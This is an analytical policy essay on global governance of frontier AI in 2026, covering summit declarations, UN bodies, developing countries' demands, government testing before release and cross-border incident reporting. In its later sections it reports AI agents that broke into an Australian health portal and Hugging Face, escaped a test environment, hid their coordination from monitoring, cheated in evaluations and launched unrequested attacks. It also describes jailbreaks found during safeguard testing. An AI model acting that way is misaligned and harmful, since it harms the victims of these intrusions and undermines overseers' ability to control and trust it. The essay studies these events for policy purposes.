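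Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the same day for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. These process duties would supply much of the evidence that OpenAI's limits depend on. Governments could start by agreeing on a few warning levels and requiring any developer whose model may have reached one to notify a public authority and wait a fixed time before release. The authority would need the power to extend the wait, because otherwise the notice would only be a filing requirement.

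## February to July 2026: what developing countries ask of a standard

Campaigners had hoped that governments would endorse a first few red lines at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, but the summit's declaration contains none, nor any of the five candidate duties. The summit was the fourth in its series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Earlier summits had stressed frontier risks, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), while India moved the emphasis to development. Few developing countries host a frontier developer, and most mainly want the means to use and build AI and a say in its rules.

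### The New Delhi declaration

The Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Other counts differ slightly, up to 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The endorsers include the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia, which are home to all twelve companies that Epoch AI credits with models above 10^25 FLOP. Twelve African countries also endorsed it, but Nigeria and South Africa did not.

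With that many supporters, the text would be a good start for a minimum standard, but it requires nothing of developers. In most sections, the endorsers only "take note" of voluntary projects on subjects such as skills, energy use and access to computing. In the passage on security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks". They also welcome a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The collection could help a small regulator test a model, but nobody has to contribute to it.

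Companies made separate promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Signatories included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). They promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymised data on how people use AI, and to improve how they evaluate models in different languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* expects them to report progress through channels such as the OECD's Hiroshima questionnaire, where nobody checks the answers. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presented the commitments as part of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", according to DT Next's *AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

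The promise on languages also matters for severe risks. If a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but complies in a language its developer barely tested, anyone with translation software can exploit the gap. Testing in many languages would protect people everywhere, including in developers' home countries.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. The resolution created two bodies, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all UN members.

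The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members and called both bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

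The vote shows that the United States, which has the most frontier developers, objects to the UN even studying the subject in this form, so a standard negotiated at the UN would probably start without American support. The 117 countries that voted in favour were approving a list of experts, which doesn't show that they want a minimum standard.

The panel presented its preliminary report at the Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. One of its members told the session on safety that the panel had documented 40 governance models and ethical guidelines. She said few had been tested, and only by the companies that develop the systems, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. She added that many countries rely on AI they cannot inspect or audit.

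Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the meeting, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, then published a summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The summary's four areas of "emerging convergence" are AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for cooperation, and they include none of the five duties.

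The safety session came closer to proposing a standard. Paula Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican minister, and Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI co-led it. In her closing account, Finlay called for a "shared minimum baseline" built on existing texts, including the Hiroshima process and the summit pledges. She also called for independent testing and disclosure. Bogantes said shared incident reporting could stop a failure in one country from recurring in another. Both were summing up a discussion, and no government had agreed to these points.

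### What developing countries ask for

The Group of 77 (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, gave the fullest statement of their priorities at a preparatory meeting in May, where it spoke jointly with China. It asked for "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" access to data, computing power and foundation models. It also criticised measures that restrict the flow of technology, a description that would fit export controls on advanced chips.

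Bogantes gave figures that help explain this demand. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. Africa attracted 3% of the world's investment in data centres in 2024.

Some critics doubt that access should be the goal. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* criticizes the Dialogue for treating more access to AI as desirable in itself and avoiding questions of economic power. A country that gains cheap access to a foreign model may become more dependent on the company that owns the model.

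In Geneva, the Group of 77 (2026) named four priorities, none of which was a duty on developers. The first was permanent support for institutions such as universities and regulators, a request for skills that goes well beyond training courses. The second was voluntary financing to pay for that support, and the other two concerned how the UN works.

These governments give more weight to languages and everyday harms than most safety frameworks do. The May statement warns about biased algorithms, surveillance, manipulation and the loss of linguistic diversity. Most of these harms come from systems already in use, and few would count as catastrophic risks under California's law.

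Even so, many developing countries have asked for firmer rules than the United States is willing to accept. The Group of 77 said in May that voluntary approaches alone are "insufficient to address systemic risks", and Bangladesh told the safety session that a global framework should include binding legal obligations.

Developing countries also want to help write the standards. The Group of 77 asks for a "strong and effective voice" in standard-setting and decisions, with governments rather than companies at the centre. Brazil's delegate, Eugênio Garcia, said that developing countries should be full participants and not merely "rule takers". He supported independent audits but insisted that each state keep the right to choose its own regulatory system. A minimum standard could satisfy both points, since it would let Brazil go further and enforce the common duties in its own way.

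The African Union's main text on AI is the Continental AI Strategy of July 2024. It is largely about using AI for development and building the necessary skills, data and infrastructure, though it also covers risks. Ethiopia's delegate told the Geneva session that fragmented rules and unequal access to technology could widen existing inequalities. He supported shared principles and compatible standards rather than a single global AI law.

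China has its own proposals for meeting these demands. The General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building without a vote in July 2024. A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. China's accompanying action plan calls for infrastructure, open-source cooperation and help for developing countries, as well as testing for risks and sharing information about threats. In the February debate on the UN panel, China urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

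A new organisation could give many countries a seat they lack elsewhere, and the references to risk testing and threat information leave some room for safety duties. But China is home to three of the twelve largest developers, so with a body in Shanghai, countries could come to depend on one host country instead of another. The joint statement in May described control of AI as concentrated "mainly" in the North, which understates China's position.

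### Who writes the rules, and who lives with them

A minimum standard written by a few countries faces serious objections. The states that host the developers decide which dangers count, and they choose the ones they fear most. Their companies and safety institutes hold the test results, so a regulator in Dhaka who is told that a model is safe has no means of checking. If the model fails, a Bangladeshi hospital or bank may suffer, with no right to a warning. The host states can then call their rules "international" and expect everyone else to follow them. Pakistan's delegate warned in Geneva of "standards that are exported rather than shared". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, added that countries with little regulatory capacity may have to align with dominant frameworks or risk exclusion from trade and investment.

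A count of who wrote and signed the main texts supports much of this:

| Text | Who wrote or negotiated it | Who signed or supports it | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | US government and companies | 16 companies, from the US, Canada and the UK | Some, voluntary |
| Hiroshima Code (2023) | The G7 and the EU | A Friends Group of 66, including Kenya and Nigeria | All five in part, voluntary |
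| Seoul commitments (2024) | Governments and companies around a UK and Korean summit | 20 companies, none from Africa, Latin America or South Asia | Most of the five, voluntary |
| Council of Europe treaty (2024) | 46 member states, the EU and 11 others, five of them Latin American | 21 signatories, with Uruguay the only one from Latin America and none from Africa | None specific to them |
| EU Code (2025) | Independent experts, for the EU | Mostly European and American companies | All five, linked to binding law |
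| UN resolution 79/325 (2025) | UN members, in talks led by Spain and Costa Rica | The General Assembly, by consensus | None |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Summit participants, hosted by India | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | None |

Developing countries took part on equal terms mainly in texts that set no expectations for developers, and had almost no part in drafting those that do. Bogantes cited a UN assessment that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions of AI governance.

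There are exceptions. India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda supported the ministerial statement on risk thresholds at Seoul, and Kenya, South Africa and Sierra Leone signed declarations later in 2026. The hosting states are not united either. China had no part in writing most of these texts. The EU has only one of the twelve developers, yet it wrote the strictest rules, over American objections. It is more accurate to say that rich countries and large companies write the rules.

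The complaint about the choice of risks is only partly right. The EU Code requires companies to assess large-scale manipulation, which the Group of 77 also worries about, and suggests that they consider privacy and the concentration of power. Other harms may belong outside the standard. Kenyan authorities can investigate a bank in Nairobi that uses a biased model to refuse loans, but they can do nothing about an unsafe training run in California. A minimum standard would be most useful for dangers like the training run. Covering every harm from AI would also bring back the wide range of subjects that made the Council of Europe talks so difficult.

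The charge is hardest to answer when it concerns test results. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes an April 2024 agreement between the American and British safety institutes to test models together and share evaluation data. Singapore and Canada later made similar arrangements with Britain. All four countries are wealthy. In the EU, developers send their full model reports to the AI Office. A government outside these arrangements generally depends on what companies choose to publish.

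### What a floor would cost everyone else

Supporters of a minimum standard can reply that it would place very little burden on most countries. The duties would bind about a dozen companies, none of them in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and a government could benefit from the tests without building its own testing agency. The standard could also protect these countries considerably, since an engineered disease would spread across borders and countries with weak health systems would probably suffer most.

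In Geneva, some speakers from developing countries seemed to accept part of this argument. South Africa's delegate credited texts such as the Hiroshima principles and the EU's AI Act with a "critical role" in setting a shared baseline on safety. A speaker for the Mexican Society for Artificial Intelligence went further and called for legally binding minimum standards that apply in every country.

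The standard would still place some burden on developing countries, however. A duty to test models before publishing their weights could delay or prevent the release of free models, which many developers in poorer countries rely on. An Indian or Brazilian company that later crossed the compute threshold would also have to follow rules that its government had no part in writing. The countries a rule is meant to protect may not have consented to it, even if it benefits them and burdens them little.

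An EU data protection official told the Geneva session that flying is safe because the same rules apply in Kabul and New York. The comparison also supports the developing countries' case, because all members of the International Civil Aviation Organization elect the council that adopts its safety standards. That council has places for the leading aviation powers and for underrepresented regions. An AI standard could likewise give hosting states a large say but not sole control.

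### Provisions that would answer the charge

Shared test results would help most. The Hiroshima Code already calls for developers to publish details of their safety evaluations. If companies complied, governments in Dhaka and Brussels would have the same information. A stronger provision, which none of the texts in the table contains, would let any participating government request the full model report in confidence. According to Finlay, UN Secretary-General António Guterres stressed in Geneva the need for common methods to verify frontier systems. Such methods could determine what the reports should contain. The New Delhi commitments could supply the rule on testing in more languages.

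A right to test results is of little use to a government with nobody to interpret them. The Group of 77 wants support for regulators. In its account of the Dialogue, eTrade for all says that developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting. Hosting states could pay for some of this help as part of the agreement. This help would cost far less than the computing power the Group of 77 also wants, and would directly improve the standard's enforcement.

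Affected countries should also hear about serious incidents. An adviser to the UAE's foreign ministry said in Geneva that when a system fails in one country, regulators elsewhere have no guaranteed way to learn of it. The Hiroshima Code asks companies to report incidents to governments but doesn't specify which governments, while the EU Code and the American state laws mainly call for reports to their own authorities. None specifically requires a developer to notify a foreign government whose people its model has harmed. Costa Rica wants countries to agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that coalitions of countries could begin with this proposal, which would not need American or Chinese approval.

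The last provision is a seat where governments and experts write the detailed standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which helps develop international AI standards, allows one member per country and works by consensus. But formal membership does not guarantee attendance. In Geneva, a stand-in presented the incident-reporting proposal from India's Center for Responsible AI because the colleague due to speak could not get a visa in time. The Group of 77 has asked for funding to help developing countries take part in AI negotiations, and a standard that offers them seats would need to provide that funding.

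## 2026: government testing before release

Sharing test results helps a government in Dhaka or Nairobi only if the results are reliable, and developers still produce most of them. A few governments also test frontier models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best funded of these testers, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, and its work shows what a testing duty would involve.

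### What a government tester needs

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists what testers need from a developer: the version of the model that customers will get, and a "helpful only" version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A refusal can hide an ability that an attacker would later bring out. For the same reason, testers want to switch the safeguards on and off and to train the model further themselves. They also want to talk to the developer's testers and see its internal results.

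Time is often the scarcest resource. The institute described three tiers of testing, with the second and third starting only if the tier before produces worrying results. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Hands-on tests by specialists take another one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, which can include trials of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model than without it, take several more weeks. All three together could easily take more than a month. To save time, the institute writes its tests and draft reports before a model arrives, and it has considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model.

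The institute has over 100 technical staff, compared with the 40 people who worked on AI safety at the EU's AI Office earlier in 2026. Other governments would struggle to match that. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that rigid promotion rules frustrate specialists and that security clearance can exclude experts who haven't lived in Britain for long.

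Both sides also need secrecy. The company hands over an unreleased product, so the institute limits access to named staff and uses code names for each company and each pre-release test. The institute asks companies not to log its questions, because a developer that saw them could train its model to pass. The British trade association techUK (2024) explains that the institute also withholds its detailed results and methods from the public to prevent manipulation. Other governments therefore see little more than a summary.

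### From Bletchley to the American review

At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several companies agreed to let governments evaluate their models. By May 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute had tested one frontier model before its release. The American safety institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December.

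The Trump administration renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and renegotiated its agreements. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

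On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a second voluntary scheme, for testing models' hacking abilities. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make American AI less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency set a threshold for "covered" models through a classified process (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. A clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence. The White House finished the scheme by its August deadline, according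 to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026).

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British testers new models until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1, and said only a group of American organisations had access to it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra.

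The White House soon dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But the episode showed that voluntary access is fragile, because Britain can test an American model before release only if the developer agrees and the White House doesn't object. Within three years of Bletchley, Britain had lost access to at least one important model.

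### What the 2026 tests found

Much of the British institute's published testing in 2026 was about hacking. In one common format, "capture the flag", a model has to find text hidden in a target computer system, so a program can score the result. In a harder format, the model has to break into a simulation of a whole network through a long series of steps.

The AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview continued the earlier progress on capture-the-flag tasks and did significantly better than its predecessors on the simulated attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish.

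The institute also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. In about six hours, its testers found a way around them that produced dangerous answers to every malicious prompt they had prepared, according to DigitalToday, a Korean news site. OpenAI issued a patch, but a configuration problem kept the testers from fully checking whether it worked.

The test of GPT-6 Astra measured what the model would do without being asked, as well as what it could do. In a simulation, testers recorded how often it carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, which is an attack through software that other people rely on. With OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, a pre-release version completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. Customers get the model with the filters on, so these figures don't show how often the released product would do this.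 But they suggest that the newer model needed closer supervision.

There is no public sign that any of these findings stopped or delayed a launch. The institute published the Astra result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model with restrictions. The institute may have told OpenAI privately before then, but OpenAI was already treating Astra as a critical risk because of its own tests. The UK government says the institute's findings strengthen safeguards and help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". The GPT-5.5 patch supports the first claim, but the second is harder to check because companies rarely explain what a government test contributed to a decision.

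### Comparing results between countries

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a network of safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network took its present name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

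The network ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The published lists of participants for these two exercises don't name the United States, although most frontier developers are American.

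The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, so they reveal more about how to compare results than about which models are safe. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for independent evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) states that evaluators who want comparable results must consider both the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them.

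These details can change the outcome of a test. The British institute found that agents solved harder tasks when it let them use more computing power, which also changed its estimate of how fast the whole field was advancing. An institute that stops its agents early could therefore place a model below a threshold that another institute finds it has crossed. The British institute also found that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Scores from different countries are hard to compare unless their institutes treat cheating in the same way.

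Some of the information needed for a comparison is dangerous. Canada's institute recommends being open about the purpose and method of a test, but withholding material such as questions on biological weapons and successful ways around safeguards. Keeping this material out of publications is sensible, but an institute checking another's work would need to see it in confidence.

### Three legal forms

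Governments get to test models in different ways, or require companies to do it:

| | United Kingdom and United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a test | The developer agrees to it | The AI Office demands access | A company wants to offer a public service |
| Who tests | Government specialists | The AI Office | The company, which also registers with the authorities |
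| Main subject | Severe risks, especially hacking | Compliance with the AI Act, including severe risks | Content |
| Must the launch wait? | No | No, though the AI Office can later order changes | In practice, yes |

A voluntary agreement can produce good tests because the company cooperates and its engineers help. But a company can refuse at any time, and companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse.

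The European power, in force since 2 August 2026, also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports that the power extends to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts a model, although the article gives a start date a year too early. The AI Office has no duty to test every model, and its staff is too small to do so. The power is therefore better suited to investigating a suspect model than to checking every model before launch.

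China's content assessment is the only one of the three that routinely holds back a launch.

### What stands in the way of an international duty

If a minimum standard required government testing before release, it would have to specify which government does the testing. The developer's home government is the obvious choice, because it can already compel the company and protect secrets. The United States would then test most frontier models, but its government has said it does not want such testing to be binding. In a statement quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House called model oversight "government overreach" that would chill free speech and innovation. American states may also choose to test models themselves rather than leave it to the federal government. New York has set up its own centre to evaluate advanced systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

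Other countries would then have to decide whether to trust the result. The threshold in the American order comes from a classified process, so a foreign government may not be able to find out what makes a model count as dangerous. The testing government might also keep quiet about a weakness that its own intelligence services could use.

Sending the model to several governments would reduce the need for trust but increase the risk of theft. Each government would need secure computers and probably a version of the model without safeguards, the version a thief would most want. A developer could instead let testers use the model remotely on its own servers, but the testers would have to trust the developer not to record their questions.

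Delay would be manageable with one tester but not with many. If ten governments each tested for 30 days, one after another, they would delay a release by 300 days. They could test at the same time, but the company's engineers would have to support ten teams, most of them asking similar questions.

### One test that several countries accept

Mutual recognition would avoid most of this repetition. One approved institute would test a model, and the other participating countries would accept the result.

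An agreement to accept other countries' test results would need a list of approved institutes, a common method and a fixed time limit. The countries that did not run the test would also need the full report in confidence, and the right to retest if they had a specific reason to doubt the result. They could divide up the extra work, with Kenya testing in Swahili, for example, and Japan in Japanese.

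Parts of this already exist. Britain and the United States test some models together, and Britain signed an agreement with Australia and a joint statement with Germany in 2026. The network's guidance could become the common method. In July 2026 the British institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which found that the model trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. This shows that the two institutes can agree on a result, though the case was easy because neither country had a commercial interest in protecting the developer.

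Aviation regulators have long relied on each other's certificates, but after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, European regulators carried out their own test flights before letting the plane return to service. An AI arrangement would also need to let regulators run their own tests when they doubt another country's results.

Countries also have less to recognise than in aviation. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. Methods have improved since, but the cheating and the effect of computing limits suggest this is still true. Countries could recognise each other's findings about what a model did in a test, and each decide for themselves whether that was acceptable. China would probably be outside such an arrangement at first, because it is not in the network and tests mainly for something else.

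### Standards without a government veto

OpenAI wants countries to agree on how to test, but not to make a government test a condition of release. In September 2026, it proposed that the United States lead work on global technical standards through CAISI and its counterparts in other countries. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", according to the text quoted in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). Each government would decide whether to write them into its own law. OpenAI argued that differing evaluations make it harder for countries to compare risks, according to NDTV Profit.

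Other governments and some American legislators want to go further. After an OpenAI agent got into a government health website, Australia announced on 10 November that it would require frontier companies operating there to allow independent evaluation of their models, with "significant penalties" for breaking the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came without a draft bill, a start date or thresholds. The announcement also does not make clear whether the evaluation must come before release.

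A bill in the US Congress is more specific. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on the same day. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or deploying them after a substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review.

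These positions are closer than they appear. Australia could use OpenAI's standards as the method for its compulsory evaluations, because OpenAI would let each country decide whether the standards are legally binding. The main disagreement is about what should happen when a test goes badly. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer decides unless national law requires something else, while under the bill the developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations. OpenAI's call in November for limits on AI's intelligence weakens its case against reviews, because someone would have to judge each developer's safeguards.

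I think a minimum standard should require developers to give a recognised institute access to a model before release, but should not require the institute's approval. The institute would get a version with reduced safeguards and a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to test it. Countries could add a power to block releases if they wanted one. Without a time limit, an understaffed agency could delay a model without finding anything wrong with it.

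### When release is already too late

Even the strictest test before release cannot prevent harm that happens before the test. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists internal misuse, theft and harmful actions by autonomous systems among the dangers that arise before a model's public release. The break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model was one example. Under the congressional bill, the NSA's review could start after such an event.

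Developers have begun to run some of their own checks earlier. According to OpenAI's safety overview, the company introduced an alignment evaluation for Astra, which tests whether the model acts against people's intentions and can block it from internal use. But a company that checks its own model has the same conflict of interest whether the model is for internal use or for sale, and outsiders are less likely to hear about a failure in the internal case.

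The British institute suggested in 2024 that testers should examine a model when it overtook the best existing models, even during training, and again when the company gave it new tools or outsiders found ways to get better performance from it. This would fit the risk better than a single test before launch, but would require much more work from developers and testers. A developer saves many versions of a model during training and could not wait a month for each one to be tested. A workable duty might require quick tests during training and a full test before employees or agents use the model widely inside the company.

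Earlier testing can itself be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a test. In the summer of 2026, the British institute also found that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. By October it had tightened the security of its test systems. A testing duty would therefore need security rules for testers, including government testers.

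## Summer 2026: reporting serious incidents across borders

A developer may be the only one who knows what its model did to someone else. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website and into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Australian agency didn't notice, and Hugging Face noticed but couldn't tell whose agents were attacking it. A duty to report serious incidents is most useful in cases like these, but the rules in force that summer covered them poorly.

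### What happened, and who knew when

The Australian break-in came first. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a portal run by another, Services Australia. The portal publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the agent retrieved both public and non-public files from it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

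The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it the next afternoon. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the country's digital intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute were not told until 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His disappointment was justified, but his own government accounted for nine of the 92 days between the break-in and the call to his office.

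OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills with the usual safeguards off when they escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which found the problem before OpenAI did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI agent hack*, a Reuters report based partly on unnamed sources, describes how Hugging Face contained the attack, announced it and called the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI staff had only just found clues in their own logs. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not describe them.

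| | Medicare portal (Australian time) | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI learns of its role | By 12 August | 18–19 July |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 10 September | About 20 July |
| A government hears | 10 September, as the victim | By about 20 July, from Hugging Face |
| The public hears | 24 September, from Albanese | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |

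OpenAI also informed law enforcement and other authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to a spokesperson cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI AI Hacked Hugging Face In Hours, Attack Could've Taken Humans Weeks*. The spokesperson did not say when OpenAI informed them.

OpenAI's own report of 26 August, summarised by Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, describes an earlier warning. By 26 May, models in testing had used a software flaw to reach the open internet, and an internal team had noticed. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

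Other developers had similar cases. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had breached three companies' systems during tests after a configuration error gave it internet access, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

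### The reporting rules compared

The rules differ in their deadlines, but the bigger difference is in what they count as an incident.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights, or a serious cybersecurity breach, involving the model | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | AI Office | No general duty to publish |
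| California | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after weight theft or loss of control; a model that deceives its developer and so shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or a body such as the police in urgent cases | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, from January 2027 | Modelled closely on California's list | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No general duty to publish |
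| Korea, article 32 | No single event; companies must monitor and respond to incidents | None | Ministry of Science and ICT, which gets the results | No duty to publish |
| China's cybersecurity reporting rules | A sufficiently grave incident on an operator's own network | 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator | Cyberspace, police or sector authorities | No general duty to publish |
| Hiroshima Code | Incidents, undefined | None | Governments, industry, civil society and academia | Left to the company |
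| Seoul commitments | None; companies "work toward information sharing" | None | Other companies and governments | Left to the company |

The EU Code's deadline applies only to the first report. A company then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute. The company must also watch the news, research and incident databases for signs that its model caused harm. In California, members of the public can also report critical incidents, so a victim does not have to wait for the developer to do so.

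China's cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, have the shortest deadlines, but they require whoever runs the affected network to report. According to the Future of Life Institute, article 14 of China's content rules for generative AI requires providers to remove unlawful content promptly and to report both that content and misuse by users to the authorities.

In September, OpenAI added its own voluntary scheme, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case in which a model departed from its goals, instructions or safety limits, and the company's safety teams decide whether to publish it. The target times are six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, although they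 are the ones outsiders most need to hear about. The Hugging Face attack would have been one of these, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

### Which rules would have caught the break-ins

The Hugging Face attack fits the EU Code best. If it was a "serious" cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had to tell the AI Office within five days of learning of its role, or by about 24 July. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, so it had enough information to meet that deadline. The main doubt is whether the AI Act's research exemption covers a model in testing. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not describe as unreleased, also took part, which may weaken the case for an exemption.

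Nobody died in the incident, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that California requires for a catastrophe. But the state's law also covers a frontier model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, unless the developer was running a test meant to provoke that. OpenAI was testing for hacking when its agents got around restrictions on messaging each other and tried to hide what they had done. If the law covers this behaviour, and if the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to report it by about 3 August. OpenAI could reasonably dispute that the risk was materially higher. California keeps these reports confidential, so the public can't easily find out how OpenAI interpreted the law.

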